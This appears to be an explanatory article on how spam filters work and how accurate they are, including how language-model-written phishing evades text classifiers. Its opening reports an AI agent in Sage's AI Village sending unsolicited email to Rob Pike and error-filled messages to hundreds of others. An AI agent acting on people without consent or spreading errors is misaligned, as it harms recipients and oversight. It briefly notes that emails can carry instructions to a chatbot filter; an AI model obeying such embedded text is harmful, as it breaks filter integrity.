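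In a third case, no person chose the recipient or the text. In December 2025, the nonprofit Sage's AI Village project gave a group of AI agents (language models that can operate a computer by themselves) the shared goal of performing random acts of kindness. On Christmas Day, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 sent an unsolicited email to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, to thank him for his work. Pike responded furiously on social media, condemning the AI industry for consuming resources, damaging society, and then having a machine thank him.

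The programmer Simon Willison, who traced the email to AI Village, objected that the experiment took up the time of people who had not agreed to take part, and thought a human should decide whether to send such messages. The email was about Pike's own career and would not have suited any other recipient, so it arguably falls outside Spamhaus's definition of spam. But by the project's own account, its agents had earlier sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks, most of them containing factual errors. After the complaints, Sage instructed the agents to stop sending unsolicited email.

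## How does a spam filter decide, and how accurate is it?

A spam filter combines evidence about a message's sender, contents and recipient into a score, and treats the message as spam if the score passes a threshold. In independent tests, good filters stop more than 99% of ordinary bulk spam. They can do much worse against fraud aimed at particular people. The best-known accuracy figure, Gmail's 99.9%, comes from Google, and nobody outside the company can check it.

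### The sender's record

Blocklists and sender reputation let a provider judge a message before it arrives. If an address sent 50,000 messages yesterday and users reported a tenth of them as spam, the provider can refuse today's messages without reading them. *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* (Kumaran, 2022) lists the network address, the domain, authentication and user feedback among the signals Gmail considers.

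Checking a sender's reputation takes little computation, and a spammer can't improve that reputation by rewriting the text. But a new domain has no record, and a provider that refused every unknown sender would block every new business. Fraudsters can also send through a company with an excellent record. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) describes a phishing email that impersonated a Danish domain company and threatened to suspend the recipient's domain. It was sent as a notification from Jira, a service-desk product, so it came from the same trusted servers as other Jira notifications.

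Virus Bulletin's *VB ESA* (2026) shows at what point Microsoft 365 stops spam. In May 2026 the testers sent 25,610 live spam messages to two accounts that used Microsoft's basic filter.

| What happened to the message | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft rejected it or could not deliver it | 12,327 | 7,973 |
| Microsoft held it in quarantine | 5,510 | 10,323 |
| It went to the junk folder | 7,635 | 7,204 |
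| It went to the inbox | 138 | 110 |

Almost all of the spam stayed out of both inboxes, but the rejected share was 48% in one account and 31% in the other. The accounts had different add-on filters, which may explain some of the difference.

### What SPF, DKIM and DMARC verify

A bank that owns the domain bank.example can use SPF to publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server checks whether the connecting server is on the list for the domain in the message's return address. Recipients don't normally see that address, and SPF doesn't cover the "From" line that they do see. Some legitimate mail also fails the check, because a server that forwards a message usually isn't on the original sender's list.

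With DKIM, the sending server uses a secret key to calculate a signature from the message's text and some of its headers. The bank publishes a matching public key, which the receiving server uses to confirm that someone with the bank's secret key signed the message and that nobody has changed the signed parts since. But any domain can sign a message, even if it isn't the one in the "From" line.

A message passes DMARC only if the domain in its "From" line matches a domain that passed SPF or DKIM. The bank can also publish a request that receivers deliver, quarantine or reject messages that fail.

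| Message | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster puts bank.example in the "From" line but uses another domain for the return address and signature | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| A fraudster registers bank-refunds.example and uses it throughout | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| A fraudster writes from a supplier's hijacked account | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The second fraudster passes because the three checks establish which domain sent a message, and that domain did send it. They can't establish that the domain's owner is honest or has any connection to the bank. Authentication is still useful because it makes it harder to forge a bank's exact domain, and it lets providers assign a reputation to a domain that others can't easily impersonate. This is one reason large providers now require bulk senders to authenticate.

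The third case also occurs in practice. Răileanu and Luca found a fake purchase order sent from a real business's Microsoft 365 account, which had probably been hijacked. The message passed all three checks, and Microsoft's filter rated it as unlikely to be spam.

### Links and attachments

Gmail blocks some types of attachment because they are dangerous, including executable programs and JavaScript files (Somanchi, 2017). For other attachments, it combines information about the file and the sender to predict which ones contain new malware. A list of known malicious files wouldn't be enough, because 63% of the malicious documents that Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next, according to a Google security whitepaper.

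A filter can check a link by looking up the reputation of its address or by opening the page and examining it. This takes time, so in 2017 Gmail began delaying some suspicious messages, fewer than 0.05% of the total, for closer analysis, according to ITPro's *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning*. A delay also gives other defences time to identify a page that went online only minutes before the email was sent.

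Fraudsters can put the harmful part several steps away from the email. The false purchase order had a short, businesslike text and an attached Word document that linked to the phishing page. In another of Răileanu and Luca's examples, an email about a salary adjustment had an attached document that linked to a page, which downloaded an archive containing the malware. A filter that scanned only the email and the attached file would have found no malicious code.

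The browser can still protect a user who clicks a link in a fraudulent email. Google's *How we’re using AI to combat the latest scams* describes a small language model that runs on the user's computer and helps Chrome judge whether a web page is risky.

### Scoring the words

Early filters searched the text for patterns that people had written by hand. In *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues objected that someone had to tune these rules to each user's mail and revise them whenever spam changed. They tested naive Bayes, a method that learns from messages people have already sorted. They admitted it was surprising that this could work, since mass mailing makes a message spam whatever its content. It works because spam tends to use distinctive language and cover subjects that are rare in other mail.

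Let S stand for spam, L for legitimate mail, and w₁ to wₙ for the words in a new message. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the message is spam is

P(S | w₁…wₙ) = P(S) · P(w₁…wₙ | S) / P(w₁…wₙ)

The formula for legitimate mail is the same with L in place of S. Dividing the first by the second removes the shared denominator and gives the odds that the message is spam:

odds = P(S)/P(L) · P(w₁…wₙ | S)/P(w₁…wₙ | L)

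The last ratio is impossible to estimate directly, because most messages contain a combination of words that has never occurred before. Naive Bayes therefore assumes that words occur independently of one another within spam and within legitimate mail. The ratio then splits into one factor per word:

odds = P(S)/P(L) · P(w₁ | S)/P(w₁ | L) · … · P(wₙ | S)/P(wₙ | L)

Each factor comes from counting. Suppose a user has sorted 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 wanted ones, and four words occur in them as follows:

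| Word | Spam messages with the word | Wanted messages with the word | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| urgent | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| prize | 80 | 2 | 40 |
| invoice | 60 | 120 | 0.5 |
| meeting | 10 | 100 | 0.1 |

Suppose a new message contains "urgent", "prize" and "invoice". Spam and wanted mail are equally common in this collection, so the starting odds of spam are 1. Multiplying by the values for the three words gives final odds of 1 × 5 × 40 × 0.5 = 100. The probability of spam is odds/(1 + odds), or 100/101, which is 99.0%. If the message also contained "meeting", the odds would fall to 10 and the probability to 90.9%. If only a fifth of the user's mail were spam, the starting odds would be 1 to 4, and the probability for the original message, without "meeting", would be 96.2%.

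Unlike the example, the version that Androutsopoulos and colleagues tested includes a factor for each chosen word that is absent from the message. If "lottery" occurred in 30 spam messages and no wanted ones, its factor would be infinite, and the filter would mark any message containing it as spam. A practical filter needs an adjustment to prevent this, such as adding one to both counts, which changes the factor to 31.

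Naive Bayes assumes that words occur independently of one another, which is false. "Prize" and "winner" often occur together, so the filter counts much of the same evidence twice, and its probability estimates end up too close to 0 or 1. It still often classifies messages correctly, because an estimate only has to fall on the right side of the threshold. Banday and Jan (2009), in *Effectiveness and Limitations of Statistical Spam Filters*, tested several methods on 8,000 messages from ten email accounts. Naive Bayes classified 96.7% of them correctly, compared with 91.7% for a neural network of that period.

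### Disguised words and RETVec

A neural classifier represents each word as a list of numbers and passes these through layers of calculations. Training adjusts the calculations until the results fit the sorted examples. Unlike naive Bayes, a neural classifier can learn from the order and combination of words, so it can treat "transfer" as suspicious after "wire" but harmless after "bus".

Spammers have long disguised words with misspellings, invisible characters and symbols that look like letters. A person still reads the intended word, but a filter with a fixed vocabulary sees an unknown one. RETVec, which Google uses in Gmail, deals with this problem before the classifier examines the message. Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RETVec*, explain how it works:

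1. The software converts up to 16 characters of each word into their standard computer codes, with 24 binary digits per character. This works for any alphabet and needs no vocabulary.
2. A small neural network compresses the resulting 384 digits into 256 numbers, which serve as the word's position in an abstract space.
3. During training, the network receives pairs of variants of the same word, with errors in up to a quarter of the characters. It learns to place the variants close together and different words far apart.

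A disguised word therefore ends up near the original, and the classifier can treat the two alike. In tests on news, reviews and short requests in many languages, RETVec made classifiers only slightly more accurate on average (88.0%, against 87.1% for the next best method), but up to 15% more resilient when a fifth of the words contained errors.

The gains in Gmail were larger. According to Google (2023), replacing the spam classifier's earlier method with RETVec improved the detection rate by 38%, reduced false positives by 19.4% and cut the model's use of specialised processors by 83%. The 38% can't refer to all of Gmail's spam, because Google was already claiming to stop 99.9% of it, and a rate that high can't rise by 38% without passing 100%. Android Central's *Gmail is now much better at detecting spam following major upgrade* adds that false negatives fell by nearly 18%. If both percentages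 come from the same measurement, the classifier's detection rate rose from about 32% to 44%. Rates that low would make sense if Google tested the classifier on difficult messages that the other layers hadn't stopped.

### Language models as classifiers

A provider can also give a message to a language model that returns a label or a score. The model is trained on far more text than any collection of sorted email contains, so it may flag an executive's request for gift cards as suspicious even if the wording is new. But it needs much more computing power than naive Bayes, which only multiplies a few numbers, so it makes most sense for messages that simpler checks leave in doubt.

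Wen (2024) reports in *Email scams surge over the holiday* that Gmail had introduced a language model trained on phishing, malware and spam. The model blocked 20% more spam than before and reviewed 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day. When a message looks risky, another AI model evaluates hundreds of signals and selects which protections to apply. In the first month of the 2024 holiday season, users reported 35% fewer scams than a year earlier. Gmail added several new features that year, so the decline doesn't measure the effect of the language model alone.

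Microsoft (2026) also uses AI to review messages that customers submit. In November 2025 it introduced a grading system that reduces the need for human review, and another tool uses a language model to sort the phishing reports that a company's employees send to its security staff. These systems recheck suspicious mail, where a few seconds' delay matters less than it would for every incoming message.

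### What recipients contribute

Somanchi (2015), in *The mail you want, not the spam you don't*, explains that clicking "Report spam" or "Not spam" trains Gmail's filter for everyone, and that the filter also adapts to each user. One person may enjoy a weekly newsletter that a neighbour hates, so Gmail can correctly send it to one person's inbox and the other's spam folder. This makes accuracy harder to define, because whether a message is spam depends partly on the recipient.

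User reports also come late, because someone has to receive a message before reporting it. Providers can then remove the remaining copies from inboxes, but some people will already have read theirs. *Seeing the Full Picture*, by Microsoft's competitor Proofpoint, gives a median of 41.7 minutes for Microsoft to detect threats that Proofpoint had already blocked.

Microsoft reports that between February and April 2026, its software carried out 96% of post-delivery removals of malicious mail in accounts that also used another company's filter. This figure covers only removed messages, so it doesn't show how many malicious messages stayed in inboxes.

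### Why filters let some spam through

A filter's operator has to choose the score above which the filter blocks a message. Androutsopoulos and colleagues derived this threshold from how much worse it is to lose a wanted message than to let a spam message through. If it is λ times as bad, the filter should block a message only when the odds of spam exceed λ, which is equivalent to a probability above λ/(1 + λ). The three-word message in the worked example had odds of 100, so the filter should block it if λ is 9 and deliver it if λ is 999.

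They tried three values of λ on 481 spam messages and 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list. These are the results for one version of their filter:

| Cost of losing a wanted message (λ) | Probability needed to block | Share of spam caught | Share of blocked mail that was spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 82.8% | 99.5% |
| 9 | 90% | 78.4% | 99.5% |
| 999 | 99.9% | 63.1% | 100% |

The highest value represents a filter that deletes whatever it blocks. At that setting, a simpler version of the filter caught 74% of the spam but lost about two of the 2,412 wanted messages. Two losses count as much as 1,998 missed spam messages, but the collection contained only 481, so users would have been better off without the filter. The researchers concluded that naive Bayes was too risky if blocked mail was deleted, but useful with a safety net. They suggested returning the message and asking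 the sender to try a private address. A spam folder is a simpler safety net, because the recipient can still find the message.

Even with a spam folder, it makes sense to tolerate some spam. Suppose a provider can choose between two filter settings. The strict one lets 500 spam messages through and sends 400 wanted messages to the spam folder. The lenient one lets 1,000 through and misplaces 100. The lenient setting delivers 500 more spam messages but misplaces 300 fewer wanted ones, so it is better if misplacing a wanted message is more than about 1.7 times as bad as delivering a spam message. A provider that considers it twice as bad should choose the lenient setting, even though it delivers twice as much spam.

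Răileanu and Luca give false positives even more weight when they rank filters. Their score is the percentage of spam caught minus five times the percentage of wanted mail blocked. Their test included 83 times as much spam as ordinary wanted mail, so blocking one wanted message lowers a filter's score as much as missing about 410 spam messages.

Changing the threshold reduces one type of error only by increasing the other, but better evidence can reduce both. In SE Labs' *Email Security Services Protection* (2022), an independent laboratory test, Google's business service got full marks for delivering wanted mail and a score below zero for protection. Microsoft did well on protection but got only 800 of the 1,100 points for wanted mail. A third product, Perception Point, got full marks for wanted mail and a higher protection score than Microsoft.

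### Five ways to state accuracy

Suppose 1,000 messages arrive, 600 of them spam. The filter catches 590 of the spam messages and wrongly catches two of the 400 wanted ones.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate, or recall | 590 of 600 spam messages | 98.3% |
| Precision | 590 of 592 caught messages | 99.7% |
| False positive rate | 2 of 400 wanted messages | 0.5% |
| Accuracy | 988 correct decisions out of 1,000 | 98.8% |
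| Spam in the inbox | 10 of 408 delivered messages | 2.5% |

All five figures describe the same filter, and Google's announcements have used several of them. In 2015 Somanchi wrote that spam made up less than 0.1% of the average Gmail inbox, and that less than 0.05% of wanted mail went to the spam folder. Van Allen (2015) turned the first figure into a catch rate in the headline *Gmail Spam Filter Getting Smarter, Now Blocks 99.9% of Spam*. An inbox with 0.1% spam corresponds to a 99.9% catch rate when about half of all mail is spam. If spam is 70% of incoming mail, the top of the range that Google gave in 2017, a 99.9% catch rate would leave an inbox with 0.23% spam.

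### Gmail's 99.9%

The percentage Google reports for Gmail has hardly changed in about a decade. Google (2013) wrote that Gmail filtered out "well over 99%" of incoming spam. In May 2017, one of its managers put the accuracy at more than 99.9%, while Somanchi wrote "more than 99%" the same month. Google gave 99.9% as the catch rate for spam, phishing and malware in 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Gmail's protections are strong and effective* (Google, 2025) gives the same figure for phishing and malware attempts alone.

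The reported volume of email Gmail blocks has barely changed either. Zand and Eranti (2017) wrote in *Understanding differences between corporate and consumer Gmail threats* that Gmail stopped over 10 million unwanted emails a minute, which is 14.4 billion a day. Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, from October 2023, gives nearly 15 billion a day, and its current product page, *Email that keeps your private information safe*, gives nearly 10 million a minute. But Gmail grew from 1.5 billion users in 2019 to more than 2.5 billion in 2024, so either the amount of spam per user has fallen considerably or Google doesn't update the figure often.

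The 2023 announcement gives the percentage and the daily volume in one sentence without stating that they describe the same mail. Dark Reading's *Google Blocks 231B Spam, Phishing Emails in Past 2 Weeks* assumes that they do. If so, the 15 billion messages blocked each day are at least 99.9% of all unwanted mail, and up to about 15 million a day still arrive. Spread over 2.5 billion users, 15 million a day is about one message per user every five and a half months. Many people receive far more, which is consistent with that average because many accounts get hardly any mail.

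A Google announcement from February 2019 is hard to reconcile with this calculation. It said that Gmail's existing defences helped to stop more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and that new software was blocking about 100 million additional spam messages a day. If those messages had previously reached inboxes, Gmail had been stopping only about 99.3% of spam. The new software may instead have refused messages that used to go to the spam folder. Google may also leave spam that it never recognises out of the total. ITPro described the 2017 figure as a share of the phishing attempts that Gmail "detects", and if that excludes the attempts Gmail misses, a result near 100% is much less impressive.

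Google did all the measuring, and outsiders can't check the catch rate because they would need to know how much spam Gmail missed, and only Google can sample its users' inboxes. Google doesn't explain in its announcements how it counts unreported spam, or whether it counts a newsletter as spam if it annoys half its readers. The later announcements also omit the share of wanted mail that goes to the spam folder, so outsiders can't tell whether Gmail has kept its catch rate steady by sending more wanted mail there.

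### Microsoft's figures and a rival's

Microsoft reports even lower error rates for Defender, its more advanced email filter. Defender missed 0.003% of malicious emails and wrongly blocked 0.001% of clean ones, according to Campus Technology's *Email Security Transparency Dashboard Added to Office 365 Defender* (2025). Customers can compare these rates with figures for their own organisation, which they can't do with Gmail's 99.9%, but Microsoft supplies both sets of figures.

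Proofpoint reports a very different result. In 696 trials at companies between July 2025 and April 2026, a median of 27.1% of the threats that Proofpoint blocked had got past Microsoft. Proofpoint also counted 408 serious threats a year per 1,000 users that got past Microsoft's filter, or about one per user every two and a half years. The count for Google's filter was 505.

The definitions of a threat must differ. If 408 misses per 1,000 users were 0.003% of all malicious mail, the average user would be sent about 37 malicious messages a day, which seems far too many. The companies in the trials were also considering buying from Proofpoint, so they may have had more trouble with Microsoft's filter than most.

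Microsoft's benchmark for February to April 2026 ranks its own product, Defender, first, with 59% fewer serious misses than the next best competitor. Proofpoint's comparison also favours its own product, though Proofpoint says "you shouldn't" believe a vendor's comparison with its competitors. Proofpoint counts threats that its own software detected, and Microsoft relies on threat data from its own systems, so each company's results are unlikely to include threats it never recognised. Microsoft asked SE Labs to review its method, and acknowledges that the industry has little transparency or standardisation in this area.

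### Independent tests

Răileanu and Luca tested eleven filters in May 2026 with 97,781 spam messages and 1,177 ordinary wanted ones. Nine of the filters caught between 99.4% and 99.99% of the spam and blocked none of the ordinary wanted mail. The free version of Rspamd, an open-source filter, caught only 68% of the spam and blocked 39 wanted messages (3.3%). The sample of wanted mail was too small to measure low error rates precisely. A filter that blocks one wanted message in 400 would still have about a 5% chance of blocking none of the 1,177.

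One product had already caught 99.99% of spam in Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam comparative review March 2016* (2016). Nearly 80% of the spam in the 2026 test came from Project Honey Pot, a network of trap addresses. Traps collect mail that spammers send to huge lists, which is the easiest kind to recognise because so many copies exist. Trap addresses don't belong to real people with colleagues or suppliers, so they are unlikely to receive fraud that impersonates those contacts.

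In the Microsoft 365 test, Virus Bulletin counted 25,502 of 25,610 spam messages (99.6%) and all 3,704 phishing messages as stopped. These totals slightly overstate the filter's performance because a message counted as stopped if either account had quarantined it, and one account delivered seven phishing messages to the inbox. Microsoft also put five of 376 wanted messages (1.3%) in the junk folder, more than a thousand times Defender's published rate for clean mail. However, the sample is small, the test used the basic filter without Defender, and Microsoft may not count junk-folder mistakes as blocked mail. Virus Bulletin warns against drawing general conclusions about Microsoft 365 from the test.

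SE Labs tests filters against mail that is much harder to detect. Its *Email Security Services Protection* (2024) reports that Google's business service detected 63% of threats in a test using advanced techniques from real targeted attacks. The service scored 89% against phishing, 50% against malware, 18% against business email compromise (BEC) and 4% against other social engineering, in which the sender manipulates the recipient into doing something harmful. The 63% overall rate is compatible with Gmail's 99.9% because targeted attacks are a tiny part of all unwanted mail. If they made up one unwanted message in 10,000, a filter could miss every targeted attack and still stop 99.99% of the total.

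## How well do filters catch text written by language models?

Filters that judge a message by its text alone usually do worse when a language model wrote it. In the broadest public comparison, seven of ten phishing detectors caught a smaller share of machine-written phishing than of human-written phishing, and nine of the ten wrongly flagged a larger share of wanted mail. The effect varies greatly between detectors. Several caught far more machine-written phishing when they also checked a message's headers, the lines that record who sent it and how it travelled.

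### Why rewording lowers a spam score

A text classifier relies on features that have accompanied spam in the past, such as certain words, spelling mistakes and sentences that match earlier spam, because it can't directly measure what a message is for. A language model can replace nearly all of these features while keeping the message's purpose.

The naive Bayes filter shows how much this can matter. Taking logarithms turns its product of factors into a sum:

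log odds = log(P(S)/P(L)) + log(factor for w₁) + … + log(factor for wₙ)

Removing a suspicious word from an email also removes its term from the sum. Suppose a language model rewords the earlier example, which contained "urgent", "prize" and "invoice", and the new words are equally common in spam and wanted mail. Each new word has a factor of 1, so it adds nothing to the sum.

| Version | Factors that remain | Odds of spam | Probability |
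|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 × 40 × 0.5 | 100 | 99.0% |
| "Prize" reworded | 5 × 0.5 | 2.5 | 71.4% |
| "Prize" and "urgent" reworded | 0.5 | 0.5 | 33.3% |

A filter that blocks any message with odds above 9 would stop the original but deliver both reworded versions, even though all three contain the same request.

If thousands of people report the same reworded message, the filter soon learns to treat its new words as strong signs of spam. But when every copy is worded differently, each new phrase appears in only a few reports, and honest senders use most of the words too.

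Varied wording also defeats duplicate matching, in which a filter compares new mail with spam it already knows. A simple version breaks each message into overlapping three-word sequences, then divides the number of sequences two messages share by the number that appear in either. Suppose two messages each have 100 different sequences. If they come from a template that changes only the recipient's name, they might share 90, which gives a similarity of 90/110, or 82%. If a model wrote each message from scratch and they share five, the similarity is 5/195, or under 3%.

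Google's RETVec groups different spellings of one word, so it doesn't by itself help a filter recognize a message reworded with synonyms. Machine-written phishing also shares more vocabulary with legitimate email than human-written phishing does, according to *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (Eskandarian, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026).

### Ten detectors on human and machine text

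In the comparison of ten detectors, researchers used public collections of human-written and machine-written email. Five of the detectors came from academic research. The researchers call the other five industrial, but these are open-source programs, not the commercial systems that protect Gmail or Outlook. They ran every detector as its makers had released it, without further training. An earlier version of the benchmark gives these rates:

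| Detector | Human-written phishing caught | Machine-written phishing caught | Wanted mail flagged, human-written sets | Wanted mail flagged, machine-written sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureNet (academic) | 83.1% | 66.5% | 4.7% | 12.0% |
| ScamLLM (academic) | 87.5% | 64.4% | 25.3% | 25.7% |
| XGBoost (academic) | 64.6% | 65.0% | 29.7% | 36.7% |
| T5-Phishing (academic) | 63.7% | 55.8% | 54.8% | 62.8% |
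| PiMRef (academic) | 4.1% | 1.7% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| PhishingV3 (industrial) | 61.9% | 55.1% | 2.6% | 13.3% |
| SpamAssassin (industrial) | 41.6% | 26.8% | 2.8% | 7.4% |
| Phishing Email Agent (industrial) | 21.5% | 43.5% | 5.9% | 10.8% |
| Rspamd (industrial) | 14.4% | 30.7% | 2.4% | 12.3% |
| SpamScanner (industrial) | 4.7% | 3.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

None of the ten detectors is good enough to use alone. XGBoost caught machine-written phishing as often as human-written phishing, but it also flagged more than a third of the wanted mail. Rspamd and Phishing Email Agent caught about twice as much of the machine-written phishing but still missed more than half of it. SecureNet was the best academic detector, even though its detection rate fell by a fifth and it flagged wanted mail more than twice as often.

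The latest version of the benchmark combines both kinds of error in one score, the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of phishing and wanted messages that the detector classified correctly. FP is the number of wanted messages it classified as phishing, and FN is the number of phishing messages it missed. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores about 0. Nine of the ten detectors scored lower on machine-written mail. SecureNet fell from 0.78 to 0.53 and SpamAssassin from 0.45 to 0.31. The exception was Phishing Email Agent, which rose from 0.22 to 0.27.

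These averages can't show that machine authorship caused the drop, because the human-written and machine-written collections also differ in other ways. Two further tests better isolate the effect of wording. In one, the researchers tested the detectors on three reworded versions of the same 1,600 phishing messages, and the results differed significantly between versions. In the other, six language models wrote phishing messages under the same instructions. SecureNet caught only 7.4% of one model's messages, while XGBoost caught 87.8% of them. A detector that does well against one model's writing may therefore catch very little of another's.

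The detectors seem to depend more on explicit demands than on general style. Urgent language was 23 to 41 percentage points less common in phishing that only SecureNet caught than in phishing that both SecureNet and PhishingV3 caught. Requests to log in or submit information were also rarer in the messages that PhishingV3 missed. A conversational tone made no significant difference.

The researchers also found a likely reason for the extra false alarms. They scored messages for persuasive techniques, such as appeals to authority and attempts to be likeable. In human-written mail, phishing scored higher than wanted mail on every combination they reported. That gap almost disappeared in machine-written mail because the models had also made the wanted messages more persuasive, often by a larger amount. A detector that has learned to associate friendly, persuasive prose with phishing will then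 flag ordinary business mail.

### What headers add

Rspamd caught 14% of the human-written phishing in this benchmark, but 68% of the spam in Virus Bulletin's test in May 2026. Phishing is harder to recognise than bulk spam, and Rspamd also had little except text to work with in the benchmark, while the mail in Virus Bulletin's test included information about the sender.

The earlier version of the benchmark includes a direct comparison, in which the researchers gave the detectors machine-written phishing with and without headers.

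| Detector | Caught from the text alone | Caught from text and headers |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 66% | 98% |
| PhishingV3 | 75% | 98% |
| ScamLLM | 68% | 93% |
| T5-Phishing | 57% | 75% |
| SpamAssassin | 35% | 66% |
| Rspamd | 24% | 35% |
| SecureNet | 65% | 67% |

The other three detectors each gained less than three percentage points. The comparison does not include the corresponding false alarm rates, so some of the gain could come from detectors flagging more messages of every kind when they get headers. Messages from a research collection also have no current sending history to look up. A mailbox provider can check whether a server sent spam an hour ago, open the link in a message and act on the first users' reports, none of which is measured by a test of text alone.

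### Earlier tests and the 99% campus result

*The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray, 2025) summarises two earlier results. Afane and colleagues found in 2024 that established filters, including Gmail's, SpamAssassin and Proofpoint, and simple trained classifiers were substantially less accurate at detecting phishing that a language model had rephrased. Classifiers that Pajola and colleagues trained on old public collections lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy when tested on fully synthetic email.

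The result for Gmail and Proofpoint is important because most other tests leave out commercial filters. It may not apply to Gmail today, though, because Google had added its own language model to the filter by the end of 2024.

*Phish-Master* (2025) reports that 99 of 100 machine-written phishing emails reached their recipients in a real campus network. The recipients were graduate students in network security, and ten of them fell for the message. If the 100 emails were a random sample, the true delivery rate would probably be between about 95% and 100%.

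The sample size is a smaller problem than where the messages came from. They were sent from inside the organisation's own mail system, to imitate an attacker who had already taken over an account there, so they had a trusted sender and valid authentication. The Braunschweig emails had a similar advantage, since they were on an allow list when a filter flagged one in 3,949. The test also didn't compare the messages with hand-written phishing sent from the same accounts, so it cannot show whether the language model contributed to the 99% delivery rate.

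The paper's other data suggest this is likely. When the researchers analysed 500 test emails, the main reasons for filtering were malicious network addresses, phishing links and illegitimate headers, none of which depend on the body text. The campus result is good evidence that a hijacked internal account is dangerous, but very weak evidence about how well filters recognise machine-written text.

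### When the detector flags too much

Eskandarian's team, at the University of New Brunswick and the payment company Mastercard, trained detectors on one kind of mail and tested them on another. Scores were lower on machine-written mail, which the team rightly treats as a sign that it is harder to classify. However, their best small detector, after training on real mail, caught slightly more of the machine-written phishing (98.3%) than of the real phishing (97.2%).

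Going by its published accuracy, precision and recall, the detector wrongly flagged about 2% of wanted messages in the real collection and about 18% in the machine-written one. Precision on the machine-written collection was still 82% because nearly half the messages were phishing. If only 2% of 10,000 such messages were phishing, the detector would correctly flag about 197 and wrongly flag about 1,740, so nine out of ten flagged messages would be wanted.

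Training on machine-written mail alone can cause the opposite failure. The simplest network in the study, trained this way, caught only 45% of real phishing. Training on both kinds worked much better. The best small detector caught 95.4% of the phishing in a mixed collection, and 98.0% of the messages it flagged were phishing. But the test messages came from the same collections as the training messages. A provider would have to keep adding examples from new models, because detection depends heavily on which model wrote the text, as the ten-detector comparison shows.

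### Language models as filters

Language models can also classify mail, and strong ones recognise phishing well even after rewording. Toth and colleagues had a language model write six variants of each of 3,300 emails, for a total of 23,100 messages including the originals. They then asked two models, Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemini-3.1-Pro, to label every message as phishing, spam or valid, first with only the subject and text, and separately with the sender, links and attachment names as well.

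| | Qwen, text only | Qwen, with added details | Gemini, text only | Gemini, with added details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing mistaken for wanted mail | 1,190 | 882 | 33 | 13 |
| Share of spam recognised | 25.1% | 19.1% | 28.7% | 24.7% |
| F1 score for phishing | 0.893 | 0.917 | 0.939 | 0.958 |

(The F1 score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), so a high score requires both.)

Rewording the messages reduced Qwen's accuracy somewhat, but Gemini's was up to two percentage points higher on the reworded messages than on the originals. This suggests that a strong model can judge a message by what the sender is asking for, whereas naive Bayes relies only on word counts.

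The improvement from the added details is less convincing. Much of the public data had no links or attachment names, so the researchers had a language model invent them. They told it to use deceptive domains in the phishing variants and allowed real company domains in spam and wanted mail. This made the links more informative than they might be in real mail, where a fraudster can write from a genuine supplier's account.

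Both models were bad at separating spam from wanted mail. Given only the text, Gemini labelled 4,930 spam messages as valid and Qwen labelled 5,419. An unwanted advert can read exactly like a newsletter the recipient signed up for. Under Spamhaus's definition, the difference is whether the recipient gave permission, which the text doesn't show. Some of the models' other apparent mistakes were errors in the data. For example, one message labelled as phishing was a genuine enquiry from a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

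Gemini also mislabelled more legitimate messages as phishing. From the text alone, it mislabelled 398, while Qwen mislabelled 29. With the added details, Gemini mislabelled 215. Heiding and colleagues found that models detected phishing significantly better when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked what its intention was. They saw no rise in false positives, although their test included few legitimate emails.

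### Weaknesses of these filters

A spam filter that is accurate on one collection of email may be less accurate on another. In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, Tang and Li (2025) trained two older language models, GPT-2 and BERT, as spam filters, using one collection from the energy company Enron and another from a linguistics mailing list. The filters were between 98.8% and 99.7% accurate on mail from the collection they had trained on, but between 70% and 86% accurate on mail from the other. After training on the linguists' mail, BERT flagged 40% of Enron's wanted messages as spam.

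Deliberate changes to spam could also get it past the filters. BERT missed 1.2% of the original Enron spam, but between 2.8% and 100% after changes that left the spam's purpose intact, depending on the change. The worst figure probably exaggerates the danger, because the filters read only the first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each message, so some changes left them with little of the original spam to judge. When a chatbot is used as a filter, the email may also contain text that the model treats as an instruction, a weakness that *Phish-Master* also mentions.

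### The cost of reading everything

An accurate filter is only useful to a mailbox provider that has enough computing power to run it. Eskandarian and colleagues timed several models on the same type of graphics processor. The last column below gives a rough estimate of how many of these processors would have to run constantly to classify 15 billion messages a day, about as many as Google reports blocking. The estimate assumes that each test covered the fifth of the mixed collection that the researchers set aside, or about 5,500 messages.

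| Model | Parameters | Test time | F1 score | Processors for 15 billion messages a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eskandarian's small detector | 4.5 million | 6 seconds | 96.7% | 190 |
| ModernBERT | 149 million | 37 seconds | 99.0% | 1,200 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reduced version) | 1.8 billion | 56 seconds | 98.8% | 1,800 |
| Phi-4 mini | 3.8 billion | 117 seconds | 96.5% | 3,700 |

A company of Google's size could run any of these models, but the largest was the least accurate. The small detector was trained partly to imitate a larger model's outputs, a method called distillation. Its F1 score was about two points lower than ModernBERT's, but it ran six times as fast, so it would suit a small provider or a program on the user's own computer.

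Filtering every email with a full-size chatbot would be expensive. Suppose a chatbot costs $1 per million tokens and the average email has 500 tokens. Reading 15 billion emails a day would then cost $7.5 million a day, or about $2.7 billion a year. If cheaper checks classified 99% of the emails first, the chatbot bill would fall to $75,000 a day.

### Why not block machine-written mail?

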